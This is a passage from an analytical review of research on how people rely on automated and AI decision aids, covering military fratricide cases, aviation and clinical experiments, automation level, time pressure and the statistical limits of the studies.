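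Critics expect the quality of human review to suffer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a researcher at Chatham House, another British think tank, who warned that people may rely too much on the system and fail to double-check its recommendations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. To test these warnings, outsiders would need to know how long each review took, how often the AI was wrong and how often reviewers rejected its suggestions, but neither Cooper's statement nor the IDF's reply provides these figures.

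### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators know how an accident ended, and that makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. The Army board that examined the F/A-18 shootdown recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the director had done what the Army trained its crews to do.

Evidence gathered before an accident is less affected by hindsight. The US General Accounting Office published a report on weaknesses in the testing of Aegis three weeks after the Vincennes disaster. It had finished its interviews in March, four months before the ship shot down the airliner, so the disaster could not have influenced what people told its investigators. Hawley's 1992 warning has the same advantage. But people tend to rediscover such warnings only when they come true, and nobody keeps a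 list of the systems that critics wrongly expected to fail.

Explanations that blame the system can be as hard to disprove as those that blame complacency, because an investigator can trace almost any accident back to some earlier decision. *Machine Failing* attributes the Patriot and Aegis accidents partly to a "waterfall" style of development, in which engineers set the requirements early and get feedback from users late. To test this, researchers would also have to look at weapons that were developed the same way but never shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft.

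Accident reports also leave out cases where relying on the machine did no harm or saved lives. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A crew that stopped to question every classification might have let a missile through.

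The error rate depends heavily on what is counted. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. *Machine Failing* gives 25%, but that figure includes the F-16 incident, in which the battery did not fire. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, and this rarity of real threats helps to explain the high share of wrong engagements, as it does with false fire alarms. None of these figures measures how often crews saw a wrong classification and rejected it.

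The nine successes are also weak evidence that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was right to trust the system, because all nine were against ballistic missiles. The Tornado was the only target that US Patriots engaged as a suspected anti-radiation missile.

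## Does more autonomy make the errors worse?

The Patriot and Aegis accidents differ in so many ways that nobody can tell how much the level of automation contributed to each. In an experiment, researchers can give comparable people aids that differ mainly in their level of automation, and then make the aids fail. Many researchers expect a more autonomous aid to help more when it works and do more harm when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

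A decision aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none, and the two failures put different demands on the operator. If an aid for handling engine fires recommends shutting down the wrong engine, the crew have to notice the error and reject the advice. If its screen goes blank, the crew know at once that it has failed, but they have to diagnose the fire themselves. More automation could make people worse at taking over from a failed aid without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice, or the reverse.

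### Why a more autonomous aid might do more harm

People who build a plan must look at each part of the problem, but those who receive a finished plan can judge it as a whole and may never think of an alternative.

Automation may also weaken situation awareness. People tend to remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. A pilot who decided to reduce power on the left engine is therefore more likely to remember its condition than one who watched a computer do it. Manzey and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris in which people took longer to make planning decisions by hand after using an expert system. The loss was greatest for people who had only had to consent to the system's decision.

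An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002 found evidence against a third possibility, that the veto at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale discourages checking by making acceptance the default. They used an earlier version of the space-station task to compare an aid that recommended repairs with one that also carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People with the veto version spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses, and they did better when the aid broke down and they had to take over.

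The veto aid always waited for a fixed time before acting, so people could not speed things up by approving early and had nothing more useful to do during the wait than check. Manzey and colleagues warn that the two groups therefore worked under different time pressure, and that practice also affected the results. The experiment still suggests that a veto need not discourage checking if the operator has enough time to use it, but it provides little evidence about a missile crew that has ten seconds.

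### Flight planning with three amounts of help

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether giving people a finished plan discourages them from looking for alternatives. They built a computer tool for rerouting an airliner in flight and gave three versions of it to 30 airline pilots, ten per version. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

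With the simplest version, a pilot sketched a route on a map from one navigation point to the next, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another version could also find the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The most active version did all this and also proposed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem. With every version, pilots could see the same weather data and sketch routes by hand.

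Layton and colleagues designed one of the four test cases to expose a weakness in the computer, which treated weather forecasts as certain. On a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged, although a western route was safer.

| Version of the tool | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out more than one kind of route |
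|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Layton and colleagues overstated the effect when they concluded that a system's design could induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan, because one pilot in ten chose the same route without any suggestion. The difference is 30 percentage points, and with groups this small, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time.

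The pilots who were given the automatic suggestion explored more alternatives than anyone else, so having a finished plan had not stopped them from looking. Several worked out the western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence near the end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's poor route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that the western route was better. The pilots seem to have treated the suggestion as a fallback, returning to it whenever they found a fault in an alternative.

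In another case, a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, Illinois, the computer's suggestion did cut the pilots' search short. The suggested route passed close to the northern edge of a storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 took that route and none worked out a route on the other side of the storm. Of the ten sketching pilots, only two chose it and six stayed farther from the storm. Four of the ten explored both sides. The difference in final routes between the two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

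The sketching pilots had to draw their route one leg at a time, which meant zooming in on the point where the shortest path ran beside the storm. There, many of them began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. The other pilots saw the whole route on a national map, where it looked fine. Pilots trusted the forecast more when the tool gave them no reason to look closely at it, so Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation, much as Dekker and Hollnagel later objected to "complacency".

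Having less help also led to worse routes. In a third case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer than going north. Only one of the other 20 pilots did this. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the east side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

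*Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) reported results for 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith and colleagues concluded that a recommendation seen early in a person's evaluation influences both how they assess the situation and which solution they prefer. A designer might therefore hold back the suggestion until the pilot asks for it. The San Antonio case only slightly supports this, since three pilots chose the poor route when suggestions came on request and four did when suggestions came automatically.

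### Status and command displays in icing

Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tailplane stall. An aid that mistakes one stall for the other can therefore be worse than no aid.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared a status display with a command display for in-flight icing. Nine commercial pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that recommended a response, and nine had neither. Each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that real icing causes, so pilots could feel evidence that the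 aid was wrong.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the stall rates for the two displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. A correct aid thus prevented 12 stalls per 100 encounters, while a wrong one added 59. The aid reduces stalls overall only if the share of encounters in which it is wrong is below

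benefit when right ÷ (benefit when right + harm when wrong) = 12 ÷ (12 + 59) ≈ 17%

The aid in the experiment was wrong 30% of the time. If these rates held for every encounter, pilots using it would have stalled about 39% of the time, more often than pilots without it. The break-even reliability of 83% is well above the 70% average Wickens and Dixon estimated across tasks, which is expected when wrong advice leads pilots to do the opposite of the right action.

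When the information was wrong, pilots did worse with either display than with no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggested that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A status display removes only part of the danger, because a pilot who wrongly believes the ice is on the tailplane can choose the wrong recovery without being told to.

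The difference between the displays reportedly did not reappear in a follow-up study. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each, mainly to test whether pilots did better when the aid showed its current confidence. The original study had only nine pilots per group, so its evidence against command displays should count as tentative.

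Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, made a more conditional recommendation. They thought a command display might be better when a pilot must respond immediately, even if some responses will be wrong, and a status display might be better when there is more time or when a wrong response would be very dangerous. This is sensible for many tasks, but it doesn't settle which display to use in an emergency like this one, when a pilot has seconds to act and the wrong recovery could be fatal.

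In a battlefield simulation, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) also found more harm from aids that recommend decisions. Participants made command decisions with no aid, with an aid that organised the information, or with one of three aids that gave increasing help with the decision itself. Their decisions were 89% accurate without an aid and 70% accurate when the advice was wrong. According to Manzey and colleagues, accuracy fell furthest when the aid gave a specific recommendation for the best decision. Participants who see several options still have to compare them, and may then notice that the top-ranked option is a poor choice.

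### Three aids with the same wrong diagnosis

The space-station task in Manzey's 2012 experiment gave a different result. All three aids diagnosed faults. One did only that, another also listed the actions needed, and the most autonomous carried out those actions once the student confirmed them.

| What the aid did | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right |
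|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 6 of 14 (43%) | 28.3 seconds |
| Also listed the actions | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 seconds |
| Also carried them out | 5 of 14 (36%) | 20.9 seconds |

The error rates do not differ significantly, and the most autonomous aid has the lowest rate. But with 14 students in each group, the study can't rule out a substantial difference. It would have needed about 170 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates of 35% and 50%.

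One possible explanation is that the aids differed only in what happened after the students' error. All three displayed the same false diagnosis, and a student who accepted it had made the error before it mattered who would carry out the repair. In the flight-planning and battlefield tasks, the more autonomous aids provided a conclusion that the simpler ones left to the person. How much a machine does after a diagnosis may therefore matter less than whether the operator has to reach any conclusion without the machine's help. The icing study fits this explanation less well, because the command display did more harm even though both displays depended on the same wrong judgment about where the ice was.

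Manzey and colleagues did find that students with the most autonomous aid spent less time verifying its diagnoses than students whose aid only diagnosed faults. They opened as many of the necessary readings as everyone else for simple and moderately complex faults, but for the most complex ones they often skipped the adjustments needed to confirm the diagnosis. These students did not have to operate the controls during repairs, and the researchers suspect that they carried the habit of not using them into diagnosis.

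In the final 40 minutes, all three groups worked without an aid. They diagnosed faults faster than at the start and just as accurately, so they had kept their knowledge of the system. The groups whose aids had left the controls to them had also become better at keeping the oxygen within its target range, while the group with the most autonomous aid had become slightly worse. As Bainbridge's argument would predict, these students were weakest at the part of the job that the aid had done for them, although Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence as weak.

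The experiment therefore found a possible cost of autonomy for taking over and none for resisting wrong advice.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

In 2014, a team that included Onnasch, Wickens and Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Combining the results of separate studies can reveal a trend that each one is too small to establish. Wickens and colleagues still cite the meta-analysis as the main support for the lumberjack effect.

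The experiments used such different tasks that the team could not average their results directly, so it converted everything to ranks. An aid ranked higher if it took over more of a given stage, if it also automated a later stage, or both. In the space-station experiment, for instance, working by hand had rank 0, the aid that only diagnosed had rank 1, the one that also listed actions had rank 2, and the one that also carried them out had rank 3. The rules gave no way to compare an aid that does most of an early stage with one that does a little of a later stage, but none of the experiments required that comparison.

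The team then ranked people's performance with each aid, treating any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie. To measure how well the two rankings agreed, it used a correlation called Kendall's tau:

τ = (A − B) ÷ √(N₁ × N₂)

Among all possible pairs of aids, A is the number in which people did better with the more automated aid, and B is the number in which they did worse with it. N₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and N₂ is the number that differ in performance. In the space-station experiment, people took over equally well with the two less automated aids and worse with the most automated one. So A = 0, B = 2, N₁ = 3 and N₂ = 2, and τ is (0 − 2) ÷ √(3 × 2), or about −0.82.

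The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

These correlations measure how consistently people did better or worse with more automation, not how much better or worse. A correlation of −0.34 could come from several small losses or several large ones.

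The benefit while the automation worked is well established, but the harms are less certain. The team used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the expected direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. With the more usual two-tailed tests, chance alone would produce correlations at least as strong about 6% of the time for breakdowns and about 10% of the time for situation awareness, so neither would meet the conventional 5% threshold.

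The analysis also gives little evidence about how people respond to wrong advice. Its breakdown measure is how well people do a task by hand after the automation has stopped, which tests their skill and awareness rather than their scepticism. The team counted omission and commission errors as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with questionnaire answers and other measures. The icing and battlefield experiments compared aids giving wrong advice, but they contributed nothing to either measure of harm, because the averages included only their results from working automation and the battlefield participants' workload ratings. Including their results for wrong advice would probably have strengthened the case for the lumberjack effect, but the analysis does not establish that a higher degree of automation makes people more likely to follow a machine's mistakes.

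### Where the harm begins

Endsley and Kiris had suggested that a medium level of automation might be best, because it gives people some help while keeping them involved. The 2014 meta-analysis did not find a level that offered benefits without risk, and both seemed to increase with each step up in automation.

It did find what the team called a critical boundary, between aids that analyse information and aids that select an action. In six experiments that compared aids on either side of it, the correlation between degree of automation and performance rose to 0.68 for performance while the automation worked, and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever they might have to take over. The generation effect is a plausible reason, since a person who has to choose an action has to understand the situation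 first.

The figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's group, because the other four did not measure how people took over. In the one described above, students whose aid selected the actions took over as well as students whose aid only diagnosed faults. Only those whose aid also carried out the actions did worse. This result suggests a boundary one stage later, between choosing an action and performing it.

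An airline choosing between a status display and a command display needs to know at which step the harm begins. If it begins when the machine selects the action, a command display could leave pilots less able to cope without it. If it begins when the machine performs the action, pilots with a command display should keep their skills as long as they operate the controls themselves. There is very little evidence for either answer.

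### The dispute over a nuclear control room

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three tested experts at the task. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning pointed out in 2018 that the research included few real operators in complex workplaces, and questioned whether designers should use levels of automation at all. Endsley argued the same year that the level of automation remained a central choice in design.

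Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a study of professional crews in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. As Wickens and colleagues describe it, a computerised procedure system helped the crews test the plant's pressure-relief equipment. The crews either worked by hand or had one of three degrees of automation. During the test, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation did not handle the failure significantly worse, and they scored better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

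Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong instructions. In the study, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system meant to help the crew kept working. More help from a working aid might well make a broken valve easier to deal with.

This objection is correct, but the result is still relevant. If automation makes operators lose track of the system they are supervising, they should also be slower to notice or understand a fault in it. The crews showed no clear sign of this, which counts against one of the proposed mechanisms, though the full lumberjack effect remains untested.

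The two sides also disagreed over how to measure situation awareness. The nuclear study asked operators how important various readings were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open or closed. Endsley's standard method instead stops the simulation and asks people about its current state. Wickens and colleagues have the better argument, because operators may know which readings are important simply from knowing the plant well.

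Wickens and colleagues are less persuasive when they rely on the crews' own opinions. Crews reported feeling more "out of the loop" with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed this because performance had not changed, and Wickens and colleagues thought they had done so too quickly. The ratings deserve mention, but self-reports can be as unreliable as the airline pilots' memories of the false fire alert.

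The remaining objections are that the study had eight crews in each condition, so it might have missed a real difference in how they dealt with the valve, and that it did not measure routine performance. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether the crews traded better results in normal operation for worse ones in a failure. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the lumberjack effect remains an open question in real workplaces. That is more cautious than the 2014 meta-analysis, which described its results as confirming the effect "fairly conclusively".

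Other studies with non-student participants are no more consistent. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation did not correlate with any of the meta-analysis's measures. In a 2009 study by Calhoun and colleagues, Air Force personnel who were new to the task planned routes for uncrewed aircraft, and they performed worse with more automation even when the automation worked. The pilots in the icing studies did show the expected pattern, at least in the first study. The type of work and the design of the aid may matter as much as the amount of automation, and these studies differ in all three.

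### What a fair test would need

A fair test would give professionals aids that differ in autonomy but make the same mistake, and would include an unaided group facing the same cases. Every group would need equally easy access to the contrary evidence. They would also need the same amount of time, or the test would repeat the problem with the veto aid, whose users had a guaranteed wait in which to check. Researchers would then need to measure performance separately for when the aid is right, when it is wrong and when it stops working.

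Each person can meet a first unexpected failure only once, so testing the same people again does not make up for a small number of participants. Repeating the space-station experiment with about 170 people in each of its four groups, and two sessions of four and a half hours each, would take more than 6,000 hours of participants' time. Licensed pilots and reactor operators are much harder to recruit than students. It would be more practical for several laboratories to use the same task and combine their actual error rates, which would show the size of any effect as well as its direction.

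Newer AI aids further complicate the design of experiments. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) points out that people who rely on AI recommendations have to keep adjusting their trust, because the system's performance can fluctuate or conflict with other sources of information. Participants in the space-station experiment did not face that problem, because their aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then one wrong one. To study it, researchers would need to vary how often and in what way the aid is wrong during a session, using the same pattern of errors for each degree of automation.

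## Does time pressure make people check less?

In the experiment with the veto aid, people who had to wait before the machine acted used some of the wait to check its diagnosis. A shorter deadline might therefore reduce checking, but few researchers have measured checking itself. Most experiments find that people rely more on an aid when they have less time. It is much less clear whether they also accept more of its mistakes.

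### Deadlines and workload

"Time pressure" can mean a deadline or multi-task load. A deadline limits the time for the decision itself, as when a crew has 30 seconds to work out which engine to shut down. Multi-task load is the demand from other jobs at the same time, such as answering the tower. A crew can sometimes reduce its load by answering the radio later, but it can't postpone a deadline set by a spreading fire. Many studies don't separate the two, perhaps because real emergencies usually involve both.

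Suppose a pilot has no other task but only half the usual time to decide. On the mental-shortcut view, the pilot should check less, because a ready answer is most tempting in a hurry. The attention view gives little reason to expect a change, since nothing else is competing for the pilot's attention. If pilots rely on machines for good reasons, they should check less when delay does more harm, but still be wary of an aid they know to be poor. If the fault lies in the system's design, the result should depend on whether the designers left enough time for a check, since even a careful pilot cannot finish a 20-second comparison of the gauges in ten seconds.

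### Evidence that people rely more on the aid

*Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (Rice and colleagues, 2008) reported that people depended more on an aid when they were under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone mission and varied the time available and the reliability of the aid. Hurried participants were again more likely to depend on the aid. The greater dependence improved overall results when the aid was highly reliable and made them worse when it was not.

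A reasonable user would have relied on the good aid and stayed wary of the poor one. Some loss in performance with the poor aid was probably unavoidable, because hurried people also judge less well on their own. People with plenty of time tended to overrule the good aid, and Rice and colleagues suggested time pressure as a possible remedy for this underuse.

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* reports an MIT study of missile strike planning by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues. Sixteen participants, many of them students, matched missiles to missions by hand or asked a computer for a plan. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements, such as the type of warhead, but was usually not the best one available. In one scenario, participants had five minutes. In the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities,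 leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the automation were about twice as high in the hurried scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Neither participants' scores nor the sequences of steps they used to solve the problem differed significantly between the two scenarios.

The new orders also gave participants a second problem to solve, which is a good reason to ask for another plan even without a deadline. People who ask for a plan may still check it. The participant with the best score in the hurried scenario improved the computer's plan by reassigning a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. A deadline can apparently also stop people from using an aid that they have to call up themselves.

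Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied only the viewing time. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final one. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The first-answer figures below are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.

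| Time to view the faces | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Participants switched more often when they had seen the faces for less time, but they also had more wrong answers to correct. They switched about 48 times for every 100 wrong first answers when they had two seconds, and about 46 times when they had ten. They therefore seem to have switched more mostly because they needed more help, not because they were more willing to defer, a possibility Hua and colleagues also raise. Even with two seconds, participants would have done better if they had followed the system every time.

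The system was wrong about only two pairs at each time limit. On those pairs, seeing its answer reduced participants' accuracy by 44% of its starting level with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The differences between time limits were not statistically significant, but with so few system errors per person, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The faces were gone by the time participants saw the system's answer, so they could not check it against the faces at any time limit, and the experiment measures how much people rely on advice rather than whether they check it.

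### The pathologists and the ten-second countdown

Rosbach and colleagues also tested the effect of a deadline in their tumour-cell experiment. For half of the images, the pathology experts had to give their estimate within a ten-second countdown. Errors in the table are in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
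| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The countdown did not make wrong advice overturn correct judgments more often, but when this happened, the final estimates were further from the truth than they were without the countdown. Both results can hold because the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test needs in a sample.

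The weight of advice shows how an error can grow without changing the count. Rearranging the formula gives

final estimate = first estimate + weight × (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the true figure is 30%, an expert first estimates 35% and the AI estimates 5%. If the expert gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.4, the final estimate is 35 + 0.4 × (5 − 35) = 23%, which is 7 points too low. With a weight of 0.6, it is 17%, which is 13 points too low. Each case counts as one crossing of the 25% line, but the second error is almost twice as large.

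Rosbach and colleagues think something like this happened. They describe it as anchoring, which is giving too much weight to the first information received. They modelled each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without a time limit, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's 0.41. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

The evidence for larger errors is weak because it comes from only 19 cases in each condition, and the errors within each group varied widely. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a gap of this size nearly one time in five. The identical counts also don't rule out a real difference in frequency of about four percentage points, because the samples are small.

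The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 is statistically significant, but part of it may come from the way the researchers measured it. The ordinary weight of advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so they used a version that always stays between the two:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Because of the vertical bars, the new measure ignores the direction of each difference. Suppose an expert first estimates 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert's final estimate is 30%. The expert has moved away from the advice, so the ordinary weight is −0.5, but reliance on the new measure is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. Inconsistency between an expert's two estimates therefore counts as reliance. If hurried experts give more erratic estimates, their scores can rise even if they defer to the AI no more. Erratic first estimates could also distort the weights in the model, because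 they predict the final estimates less well and leave more variation for the model to attribute to the AI's numbers.

The AI's estimates still had some influence when they were poor. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own earlier estimate, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. This difference may not mean that the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, because an expert whose first estimate was far off would probably come closer to the truth on a second look even without help.

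The experts did not seem to notice any added risk. An earlier analysis of the experiment, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), found that their confidence in their AI-assisted estimates was almost the same with the countdown (3.63 on a five-point scale) as without it (3.65). On average, they were also right to use the AI when hurried, since their error under the countdown was 12.2 points with the AI and 15.3 points without the AI.

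Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because many specimens are waiting, not because each one has a time limit. A backlog is closer to multi-task load than to a time limit, so the results may not apply to routine laboratory work.

### Whether the advice comes before or after a first judgment

Deadlines sometimes increase reliance on AI advice and sometimes reduce it, which may depend on whether people see the advice before or after making their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier experiments. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time were better at departing from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed people AI advice after they had made their own decision, and those with more time were more likely to accept it.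 In both experiments, people with less time stayed closer to the answer that came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

The pathology result fits this pattern. The experts had judged each image before, but they could see the AI's estimate while they judged it again, so in effect the advice came first. The countdown seems to have kept them closer to it.

The face-matching result fits less well, because those participants answered first and still switched more often when hurried. However, the time limit applied only to viewing the faces, so it weakened their first answers without rushing their response to the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), overreliance on advice that came after a first answer rose marginally under time pressure, and the researchers thought this probably depended on how hurried people were in each phase.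 Participants under time pressure also worked significantly faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came first.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. In its two experiments, people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. When the advice came before the inspection, the shorter limit worsened performance with or without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, it did so only for those without an aid. Performance alone doesn't show how much people relied on the aid, because a hurried person can do badly by following it too much or too little. In most cases, though, people with the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone, so they did badly at least partly because they ignored good advice.

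Doctors in a hurry can also settle on an answer before any advice arrives. Mastrianni and colleagues had 35 clinicians from emergency medicine, surgery and critical care decide whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A recording of about 90 seconds described each patient, and the clinicians had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended. In half the cases, an AI system's recommendations appeared when the recording ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

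In a third of the decisions with a recommendation, the clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. When a wrong recommendation did appear, the clinicians had already chosen the right answer in 31 decisions, and they abandoned it in only two. In another 12 decisions, they had not yet answered, and they followed the wrong recommendation in six. Those 12 may have been harder cases, but the contrast suggests that making a first judgment gives some protection against wrong advice. It can also keep people from accepting correct advice. When a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had already chosen.

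All the clinicians worked under time pressure, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done with more time. They were still right more often with AI information and recommendations than with no AI (odds ratio 1.80).

### Advice during a live consultation

Newer AI assistants give advice continuously, so there may be no clear point at which a doctor has made a first judgment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one such assistant with 13 family doctors in 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 consultations, the assistant displayed possible diagnoses as it followed the conversation. In the other 120, it ran hidden from the doctor, which let the researchers count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without its influence.

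| | Doctor saw the AI's suggestions | Doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 105 of 140 (75%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Gave the AI's wrong diagnosis when it erred | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

The comparison suggests that doctors would have made most of the 29 wrong diagnoses anyway. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37. This may indicate overreliance, but the study was too small to establish it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

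Cusacovich and colleagues set no deadline, but consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer on average, 364 seconds instead of 329. In a clinic with fixed appointments, doctors would have to make up that time, perhaps by skipping questions that could reveal the AI's mistake. The assistant also appeared to help less when doctors had seen more patients in the previous two hours, but that result was not statistically significant and concerns workload rather than a deadline.

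### How long a check takes

A deadline should reduce checking mainly when it leaves less time than a check takes. According to Hua and colleagues, people with no time limit usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces, so a ten-second limit has little effect on them, while a two-second limit cuts the comparison short. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells with a brief look, so ten seconds may have been nearly enough for them too. But in the space-station task, many diagnoses took three or four readings to verify, and a ten-second limit would have prevented most full checks. Results from different tasks would be easier to compare if researchers reported the time allowed as a share of the time a full check takes.

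Giving people more information to check may not solve the problem, because they also need time to read it. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to accept or reject a computer's choice of uncrewed vehicle for each mission within either 25 or 12 seconds. With less time, people decided less accurately when to use the advice. A more transparent aid improved their decisions but did not eliminate the harm from the shorter time limit.

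Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured checking directly by hiding each X-ray and having participants uncover parts of it with the mouse. Participants had five or ten seconds per image, and in half of the trials they had an aid that was right 85% of the time. Rieger and colleagues concluded that time pressure raised the risk of missing a dangerous item even with the aid. Hua and colleagues also describe a study of medical X-rays in which people with an aid searched less of the image when they had less time.

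This is the most direct evidence that deadlines reduce checking, but it does not show that hurried people choose to leave the checking to the machine. People usually see less of an X-ray in five seconds than in ten, with or without an aid. Comparing how much the aid reduces searching at each time limit would separate the two explanations. A larger reduction at five seconds than at ten would mean the deadline made people rely more on the aid, while an equal reduction would mean they only ran out of time.

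## Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

Experts can usually check an aid's answer faster than novices and have a better idea of what a wrong answer looks like, so they should be harder to mislead, even under a deadline. How much harder may depend on the kind of expertise. Skill at diagnosing engine fires, for example, helps a pilot recognise bad advice. Years of flying with one warning system could teach the pilot when it fails, or that it hardly ever does. General knowledge of AI could make the pilot either wary of machines or enthusiastic about them.

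Whether expertise protects against wrong advice also depends on how protection is measured. Suppose wrong advice lowers novices' accuracy from 40% to 20% and experts' accuracy from 90% to 60% (invented numbers). The experts are still three times as likely to be right, but their accuracy drops by 30 percentage points and the novices' by only 20. A researcher who tests both groups only with the aid will find that experts do better when its advice is wrong, but won't know whether the advice influenced them less.

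### Pilots and non-pilots

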